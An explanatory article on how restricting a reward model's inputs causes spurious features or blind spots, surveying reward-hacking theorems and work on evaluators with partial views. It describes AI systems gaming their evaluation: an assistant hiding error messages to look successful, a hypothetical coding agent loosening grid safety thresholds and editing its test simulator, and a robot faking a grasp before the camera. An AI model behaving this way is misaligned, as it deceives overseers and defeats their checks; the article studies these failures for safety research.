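# Restricting what a reward model observes: protection against spurious features and the blind spots it creates

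## What a reward model sees, and the two ways its view can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Video games come with a score, but most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot does not, and scores written by hand tend to leave things out. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a function that takes in a description of some behaviour and returns a number as its score. Training the agent then shifts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, towards whatever raises that number.

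The reward model's score stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers or users want. A policy can score highly with the reward model while doing badly on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward and a true reward as "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

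The quality of a reward model's scores therefore depends heavily on which facts about the behaviour it receives. A model that observes everything may reward something unrelated to the task, while one that observes only what its designers thought relevant gives the same score whatever else happens. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes both failures in robots. Rewards learned directly from raw data come to depend on spurious features, while hand-picked features risk "feature under-specification", where the reward function lacks information the task depends on.

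### How human judgements become a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to modern neural networks. The policy acts, at first more or less at random. The system cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or says they can't compare the two. The reward model adjusts its scores to agree with the choices so far, the policy trains on those scores, and its new behaviour provides clips for the next round. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' built-in reward. The Atari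 games used 5,500 comparisons, with less consistent results.

Behind the fitting stands a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two attempts, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A response that scores two points higher than the other has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, while equal scores make either choice equally likely. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores affects these probabilities. For a model that adds up weighted features, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons carry information about a weight only where it affects the difference between the two things compared. A feature with the same value on both sides of every pair cancels out,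 so the data cannot determine its weight.

Chatbot developers use the same method. In the standard pipeline described by Liu and colleagues, developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model is often a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Finally, they train the chatbot on those scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because without the penalty it may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Rewards can also come from hand-written rules or from language models that act as judges, both of which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers, and what the scorer sees matters for those too.

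Robots often learn from demonstrations instead. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a demonstrator picks a path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward, and searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrated paths most likely. There are usually many such functions. A path that bends round the laptop fits "avoid the laptop", but it may fit "stay near the person" or "move in curves" equally well.

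### Relevant, irrelevant and hidden variables

The state is everything about the situation that could go into a description of it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, sort its parts with three letters:

- x: variables that matter to the true reward and that the reward model sees
- z: variables that do not matter to the true reward, whether or not the model sees them
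- u: variables that matter to the true reward but do not reach the reward model

The true reward is then R(x, u). A wide reward model observes x, z and u, while a narrow one observes only x. The labels x and u depend on what the narrow model observes, so if a designer adds one of the u variables to its inputs, that variable becomes part of x. The z variables are irrelevant to what people want, so they remain z whatever a model observes.

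A wide model typically errs by picking up a spurious feature, an irrelevant variable that happened to correlate with good behaviour in the training data. A narrow model is more likely to have a blind spot, a relevant variable hidden from the model that the policy can change without changing its score. A hidden variable that the policy can't affect, such as the weather outside, is not a blind spot, even if people care about it.

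### A mug, a lamp and a vase

Suppose a robot must deliver a mug across a dim room. The true reward is 10 for delivery, minus 8 if the robot breaks a vase, minus the effort it uses. The long route takes 3 units of effort. The short route takes 2, but the robot breaks the vase on the way. Switching on a lamp takes 0.5 and serves no purpose. A meter measures effort directly, so every reward model below subtracts the correct amount for it.

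The wide model learned from comparisons of recordings. All the successful deliveries happened in sunshine and all the failures in gloom, and no vase broke in any recording. Because delivery and brightness always differed together, the comparisons could establish only that the two were jointly worth 10. Assigning 10 to delivery and 0 to brightness fits the recordings perfectly, but so does assigning 1 to delivery and 9 to brightness, and training happened to settle on the second split. The narrow model observes only delivery and effort, so training assigned the whole 10 to delivery.

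| What the robot does | True reward | Wide model | Narrow model | Narrow model plus vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp only | −0.5 | **8.5** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Short path | 0 | −1 | **8** | 0 |
| Short path and lamp | −0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Long path | 7 | −2 | 7 | **7** |
| Long path and lamp | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Under the wide model, the robot switches on the lamp and does nothing else, for a true reward of −0.5. With brightness removed from the inputs, the robot delivers the mug but takes the short path, and the 8 points it loses on the vase cancel everything it gained. The narrow model's reward and the true reward are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because moving from the long path to the short one raises the narrow model's score from 7 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 7 to 0. The robot takes the long path only when the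 designer adds the vase to the inputs and the model learns its correct weight of −8.

The wide model had the vase among its inputs but gave it no weight, because no vase broke in the recordings and so the compared recordings never differed in that respect. A better split of the points between delivery and brightness would not have fixed this. With 5 points for each, the best-scoring plan is the short path with the lamp on, whose true value is again −0.5. To avoid a blind spot, a reward model needs both the relevant variable among its inputs and training data that includes cases where that variable affected what people preferred.

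Testing on more recordings of the same kind would not have caught this, since the wide model predicts every choice in them correctly. Tien and colleagues call the general pattern reward misidentification, where a reward model has low error on held-out data but produces poor behaviour once a policy trains on its scores. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, even though the ball and both paddles were always visible. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys.

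The table doesn't show that new comparisons can correct the wide model's error but not the narrow model's. If people compare the lamp-only run with a delivery in equally bright light, their choice raises the wide model's weight on delivery. Comparing a run with a broken vase to one without starts to give the vase its own weight. The vase comparison can't correct the narrow model because both runs deliver the mug, so the model's inputs are identical apart from metered effort, and no setting of its weights can reproduce the preference.

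It is less clear how far this favours wide models in practice, because a real state has many irrelevant parts and each may need its own comparison to show that it is irrelevant. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that wrongly favours a small red box over a large blue one. It proposes that people give the reason for each choice, because a preference alone provides too little information to rule out irrelevant features.

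### Two ways to narrow the inputs

The simplest method is an explicit mask, which deletes chosen inputs before they reach the reward model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score in all seven games because a model could have inferred the reward directly from it. They also blacked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The policy received the same masked images as the reward model.

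The alternative is an invariance penalty, a training term that teaches the reward model not to react to chosen inputs while leaving them in place. In the mug-carrying task of Hwang and colleagues, the state is a list of 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. A language model reads the user's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes the reward model for any resulting change in the reward. Hwang and colleagues preferred this to deletion because the language model makes mistakes. Deleting a number that was wrongly marked irrelevant creates a blind spot like the one in the vase example. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still teach the reward model to use that number.

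### Whose view is restricted

The reward model, the people who compare the clips, and the agent each observe what happens. The consequences of restricting observations depend on whose are restricted, and the literature does not always distinguish these cases.

Restricting what the raters see corrupts the judgements themselves. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy that has access to the full state while the people who judge it see only part. In the paper's opening example, a software assistant sends an error message where the user will not see it, and the user prefers that run because the clean output looks like success. Widening the reward model's inputs does not help, because a model that sees the discarded error message but learns from this user's choices learns to reward discarding it. Designers sometimes remove what raters cannot see from the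 target instead. Christiano and colleagues, for example, dropped penalties for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from their simulated robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

Restricting what an agent observes changes what its policy can base actions on, but not the standard by which those actions are judged. The classic case, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), involves no reward model. A network that learns to drive by copying a human driver, using camera images that include the dashboard, learns to brake when the brake light is on and drives badly on the road. If a mask covers the dashboard, it learns to brake for pedestrians. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving simulation in which policies that saw the car's past positions had 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for policies that did not.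 *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a pole-balancing agent that receives only the task's four physical variables and none of the eight misleading ones its designers had added. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each instance of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome, repeated questions to an expert.

The driving network and the mug robot both improve when something misleading is removed from view, but the risks of removing information differ between the two. Tien and colleagues tested a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, in a version of the task where the observations lack information about the food. When trained on the true reward, the robot still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. When trained on a learned reward whose model lacked the same information, it succeeded 4 per cent of the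 time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food.

### Early statements of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains both errors. It set out five research problems around an imaginary cleaning robot and is the source of the vase example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because an objective about one aspect of the world implies "indifference over environmental variables that might actually be harmful to change". The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot could do many other kinds of harm, such as short-circuiting electrical sockets or damaging walls, and that listing them all may not be feasible. This makes the good outcome in the table above less certain, since it depended on somebody having thought of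 the vase.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes the opposite mistake in its discussion of reward hacking. If a designer notices that a good cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach and rewards it for the amount used, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. One possible defence the paper lists is "variable indifference", which steers optimisation around chosen parts of the environment. The paper warns that the variables a designer targets must be the ones people care about, not partially observed versions of them. Another, "adversarial blinding", restricts the agent's view instead of the scorer's by keeping the agent from understanding how its reward arises.

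The problem turned up in an experiment a year later. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters judged it from a camera image, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The raters could not judge depth well, so they could not reliably see the gap between hand and object that distinguished this from a real grasp. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help them estimate depth. Giving the reward model the distance between hand and object as an extra input would not have been enough if the raters had kept approving the wrong clips.

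## Theorems on rewards that leave out part of the state

The mug robot broke the vase because breaking it saved a little effort and the narrow reward model did not penalise it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed when such an omission must eventually cause harm, whichever agent optimises the reward. Their result assumes that everything people value draws on the same limited resources, so an agent can always get more of what the reward counts by giving up what it leaves out.

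### A model with limited resources

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. True utility, which serves as the true reward, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each state has a cost that rises in the same way, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

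The person can't write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). These J attributes correspond to the x variables of the mug example, and the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned", correspond to the u variables. Nothing in the model corresponds to z, because the person values every attribute. The robot changes the state gradually, always within the feasible region, and its proxy utility eventually approaches the highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about the search, so the theorems cover any optimisation method that meets these conditions.

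Theorem 1 states that if the state converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the robot settles in a state where some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and reduces the cost, which allows the robot to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy utility, so the state where the robot settled was not the maximum.

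This argument does not use true utility, so Theorem 1 alone does not show that the final state is bad. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where that state is ideal. Two attributes, a and b, can total at most 5, true utility is a + 2b, and the proxy counts only b. Setting a = 0 and b = 5 maximises both the proxy and true utility.

### Four attributes of a recommender system

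Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality.

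Suppose the system starts with a chronological feed that scores 1 on each of the rewarded attributes and 7 on each of the others, and that no attribute can fall below 0. This start and these floors are illustrative choices. The squares already total 100, so any gain has to come at the expense of something else. If the two rewarded attributes rise together while the other two fall together, the system passes through these states:

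| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, and cutting diversity from 7 to about 6.8 frees them. Each further gain requires a larger sacrifice, and past (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss exceeds the gain. The proxy still rises, so someone who watched only the proxy would miss the decline in true utility. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86.

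The model allows many routes besides the one in the table, and some might never come near the peak of 20. Every route ends at the same point, because only one feasible state maximises this proxy, but that point depends on the floors set for diversity and well-being. If both floors were 3, optimisation would stop at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), where true utility is 18.8 and the users are better off than at the start. If both were 1, the users would end up as well off as they began. The numbers in the example don't come from an actual system, so it would take simulations and field studies to find out whether real recommenders follow such a curve.

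### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can grow without bound. The condition, called compactness, is that for every level of true utility, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have at least that much utility is closed and bounded when the floors are ignored. This means that moving the state far enough in any direction eventually either exceeds the cost limit or brings true utility below the given level. If compactness holds, optimising the proxy brings true utility below any given level, however low, once the floor of an attribute the proxy leaves out is low enough. If compactness fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one proxy.

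The proof extends the swap from Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy utility in the set of feasible states with at least the given true utility. If an unmentioned attribute can go lower than it is in that state, the robot can trade some of it for more proxy utility. The maximum of the proxy therefore lies outside the set, and a robot that approaches the maximum has to leave the set.

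An example from Neth shows how the floor affects true utility. Let true utility be happiness plus beauty, let the proxy count only happiness, and require that 2^happiness + 2^beauty be at most 20. With a floor of 0 for beauty, the proxy is maximized when happiness is about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. Lowering the floor to −10 raises happiness only to about 4.32 but reduces true utility to about −5.7. The robot gives up 10 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness because the proxy ignores beauty.

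The recommender example does not behave this way, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Below zero, lowering diversity further uses up resources instead of freeing them. The proxy's maximum therefore stays at zero diversity and zero well-being however low the floors are, and true utility there remains about 14.1.

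Neth raises two objections to using Theorem 2 as a general account of why proxies fail. The first is that optimizing a proxy can raise true utility when there are floors. With a floor of 0, the happiness proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, but lowers it in a world that starts with 3 of each. The second is that the theorem does not cover utilities that have a lowest possible value. Every state then has at least that utility, so the feasible states extend downwards without end and compactness fails. Neth's example passes happiness plus beauty through an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1. This does not change the ranking of states or the robot's final state, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

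Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, proxy optimisation that converges must then leave people worse off than they began. The condition depends only on how true utility ranks states, so applying the S-shaped function does not affect it. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender's starting state does not meet it, because a system with no diversity could still reach a true utility of 17.3 by sharing the budget among the other three attributes. The proxy still does harm because it removes both diversity and well-being.

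None of these results gives a speed. They describe where optimisation ends, and a system that stops early may never get there.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up prevent the loss, and that combining them leads to the best feasible state. Throughout, they keep the compactness condition and also assume smoothness and diminishing returns (concave utility and convex cost).

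One repair is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to true utility with those starting values filled in, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is hard to achieve because a robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. The repair can also rule out benefit along with harm. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only 2 of the 100 units for the rewarded attributes, and (1, 1) is already the best use of those.

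The other repair lets the person look at the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This is not enough on its own, because a wasteful enough robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the first check. The best guaranteed result then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits only as far as the gain in the proxy requires.

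The choice of attributes for the proxy then depends on their sensitivity, the extra utility an attribute brings per unit of extra cost. Theorem 3 states that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot's gains in the proxy are also gains in true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to its value when the person chose the proxy. The person chooses again before the state moves too far, which requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks.

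In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start that is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was the right one at first. When all four attributes equal 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1. The designers should switch the system off at that point, because keeping the proxy any longer causes the damage.

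The combined repair includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in each round and holds the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the first round trades diversity for ad revenue until both are 5. The second round does the same with well-being and engagement quality, giving (5, 5, 5, 5).

Neth objects that these repairs assume away the original problem. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the designer must in principle be able to measure all of them, and calculating sensitivities requires knowing true utility. Someone with all that information would hardly need a proxy. The objection applies to masks because the theorems permit a reward that leaves out most of the state at any one moment, provided that a person who observes the whole state keeps deciding what to leave out. Human raters often do not observe the whole state, and the theorems do not support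 a mask that designers fix before training and never revisit. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping optimisation once things are getting worse. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to establish when effects are delayed or have several causes.

### All the attributes with the wrong weights

Theorems 1 and 2 would not apply to a proxy that included every missing attribute, but optimising it could still lead to low true utility. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Its theorem concerns the states in a bounded feasible set where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If true utility is at or below some level in at least one of these states, then optimising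 some proxy of this kind drives true utility to that level or lower. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, and for some weightings its best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely.

The recommender can also do worse with a reward that includes all four attributes than with one that includes only two. If the reward counts ad revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, its maximum is near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where true utility is about 10.3. Rewarding just two attributes equally results in a true utility of 14.1. Similarly, the wide model in the mug example had the vase among its inputs but gave it no weight. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. Their model does not show how likely training is to produce one.

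### Rewards that merge distinctions

The results above depend on trade-offs between attributes. Skalse and colleagues don't assume such trade-offs, because their definition of a hackable pair of rewards depends only on how the two rank policies. Under this definition, one kind of narrow reward is harmless, and they call it a simplification. A simplification treats some policies as equally good although the true reward distinguishes them, but it never reverses a ranking and it preserves every tie in the true reward.

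In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is a simplification, since it treats the rooms as equal but never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), while the true values are 2.5 and 3.

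Leaving out a room altogether requires just as much care. If every room is truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. (It is not quite a simplification, because the proxy ranks the attic above the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them equally.) If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way, so the pair is hackable. Roughly, an omission is safe only if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing that remains. A designer who masks many minor inputs could easily break that rule even if none of them seems important.

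Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 per room. A robot that cleans the kitchen nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.9 under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic gets 1 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

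Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study, which has finitely many states and actions. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest for a robot that can pick a policy at random at the outset. The robot can match the value of any policy by mixing the best and worst policies with suitable odds. If the proxy and the true reward require different odds, a mixture with odds in between is better than that policy according to one reward and worse according to the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible does not remove the problem.

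For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but it may be able to give only a few of the policies the same value. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and giving any three of them the same value forces the reward to be constant.

These results don't separate narrow rewards from wide ones as sharply as they may seem to. A wide reward model that gets one weight slightly wrong usually ranks some pair of policies incorrectly, so it is hackable too. The definition also counts disagreements that training would never encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they cite an experimental study in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

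### What happens to a hidden variable

The theorems fit together once one asks what changing a hidden variable does for the score. There are three possibilities.

**The omitted variable does not affect the score, and it drifts.** Suppose the person with the mug is left-handed and the robot can set the handle to either side with equal effort. If the reward model ignores the handle, both sides score the same, so the result depends on the initial policy and on chance. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it requires every attribute to use up resources. The nearest result is the wasteful robot example, which shows how bad drift could be but not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies only if the change brings some small gain in score, and even then it does not predict which way the variable will move. The penalty that chatbot developers use to keep a model near its starting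 point offers some protection, because at the optimum of the penalised reward, two answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had before training.

**The omitted variable competes for resources, and optimisation lowers it.** Diversity in the recommender example is such a variable. Theorem 1 gives the end point, and Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited loss. This is the only one of the three cases where the theorems predict both which way the variable moves and where it ends up.

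**Changing the omitted part of the state makes a high score easier to reach, and the agent changes it on purpose.** The vase example belongs here. It can be made to fit the resource model, since keeping the vase intact takes a unit of effort, but other examples do not fit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains power-grid software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The resource model does not fit this example because the agent saves no resource and no attribute has to fall to its minimum.

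Skalse and colleagues' framework does apply, because it requires no budget, but it shows only that some harmful change in policy would raise the score. Whether the agent finds that change depends on whether the best-scoring policies include it and how well the agent searches. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a related result for language models. It defines the true reward as the training reward plus a missing term, and shows that a policy can be optimal for the training reward even though a different first action would earn more true reward.

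None of these outcomes does harm when the variable is irrelevant. The lamp in the mug example may end up on or off, and the only loss is the effort of switching it. Because the proof of Theorem 1 never uses true utility, it also implies that a variable that takes up resources and that nobody values, such as a decorative banner on the recommender's page, would be driven down, and people would gain from the space it frees. The theorems therefore give no reason to keep z variables in a reward model's inputs. The danger they describe comes entirely from leaving out u variables, including any that a designer has mistaken for z.

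### How much a safe reward must specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer must convey about the true reward before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise the resulting proxy. They compare two baselines. An agent that acts without any information is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two agents.

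Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary reward achieves. The division by p reflects the fact that the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward must identify many.

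This result strengthens the earlier ones in that it requires neither a budget nor attributes of which more is always better, and it applies to wide reward models as well as narrow ones. Giving a reward model the full state as input does not make it safe if the designer has conveyed too little about which states are good.

The theorem applies less widely in another respect, because it assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. The recommender example violates this assumption, since once designers know that utility is the sum of four attributes, one short formula gives the value of every outcome. The bound also varies enormously with its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-reward level of 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes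 for their coding agent, but that figure rests on rough guesses about the inputs.

A second version of the theorem allows outcomes to be grouped when they have equal true reward, and a correct mask groups them this way. If brightness is irrelevant, outcomes that differ only in brightness belong together, and the designer needs to convey one value for the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would hardly reduce how much the designer has to convey. Their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, so that reaching the group is no easier than reaching one particular member of it. That assumption is doubtful for a mask that removes a lot of irrelevant detail, because an agent would then have many ways to reach the group. If the mask hides a variable that matters, the outcomes in a group don't share the same true reward and the theorem doesn't apply.

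Their final theorem is less pessimistic. However little information a proxy can carry, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure let the agent do better than the uninformed baseline, provided that the policies tied for best without information are not all equally good in reality. The recommender's rise from 16 to 20 is a similar improvement. The theorem guarantees that a safe level of pressure exists but does not show how to find it. In the recommender example, the proxy does not indicate where the peak is, and the designers could recognise it only by measuring the diversity and well-being that they left out.

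## Models of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened

The proxies in those theorems don't depend on what they leave out. But people who judge a partial record guess at the missing part, and their ratings depend on the guess. An agent can therefore raise its rating by changing what people believe about the part they don't see, even when doing so frees no resources. Lang and colleagues worked out when training on human comparisons rewards an agent for doing this.

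### What training learns from a guess

An episode is a sequence of states, and its true return, G, is the sum of the true rewards along it. The agent sees the states, but the raters see only observations, such as the lines of a log file. From these they form a belief, which assigns a probability to each episode that might have produced the observations. They then estimate the expected return under that belief. Their choices between two episodes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns as the scores.

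Standard training fits the reward model as if the raters had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation and there are unlimited comparisons, the fitted return is, up to a constant,

G_obs(episode) = the return the raters expect, given what they observed of the episode

Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which measures how good its episodes look. Two errors describe how far this is from the truth:

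- overestimation error: G_obs − G if that is positive, otherwise 0
- underestimation error: G − G_obs if that is positive, otherwise 0

### An assistant that can silence its errors

In the example of the software assistant that hides an error message, the assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, which earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation. The user dislikes hidden failures, so suppose that hiding one loses another point.

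The raters see only the log. A hidden failure leaves the same log as a decision to stop after the drivers, so the raters have to guess which happened. If they assign probability h to a hidden failure, they value the silent log at 1 − 6h. They value a visible failure at −4, so they prefer the silent log to an error message whenever h is below 5/6.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True return | Rating if h = 0.5 | Rating if h = 0.9 |
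|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 1 in 2 | Installs with a normal log | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 1 in 2 | Installs with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 1 in 10 | Stops after the drivers | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 1 in 10 | Installs with a normal log | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 1 in 10 | Installs with errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

Even when raters think a silent log has an even chance of concealing a failure, training on their choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, training on the choices of more suspicious raters prevents this. If it installs only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but training on suspicious raters' choices teaches it to attempt the installation anyway, because a visible failure proves that it isn't hiding one. No level of suspicion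 makes stopping the highest-rated choice here, because an attempt with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so its average rating is always higher.

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default settings log only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A "verbose" setting also reports success, but in a long log that users would prefer not to see. Suppose installing NumPy is worth 5 points, a failure loses 1 point, a verbose success loses 1 point for the long log, and half of all attempts succeed. The true average value of trying the default installation is then 2 points higher than that of stopping after Python, and the verbose one is 1.5 points higher.

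The assistant learns to skip NumPy if the raters are more than 30 per cent sure that silence means success. If they are less sure, it learns the verbose installation, which produces a log that nobody wants. At 90 per cent, skipping earns 4.5 points. At 10 per cent, skipping earns 0.5, the default installation −0.25 and the verbose one 1.5. The default installation never gets the best rating, because skipping leaves the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible error.

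### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. The trained policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and its rating are both higher, as when it hides the CUDA errors. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower, as with the verbose NumPy log. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

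Their Theorem 4.5 states that the trained policy must show at least one of these failures under three conditions: each state always produces the same observation, the trained policy has the highest possible rating but is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy it is compared with does not have the highest possible rating.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's rating minus its true return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher rating and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. The trained policy must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

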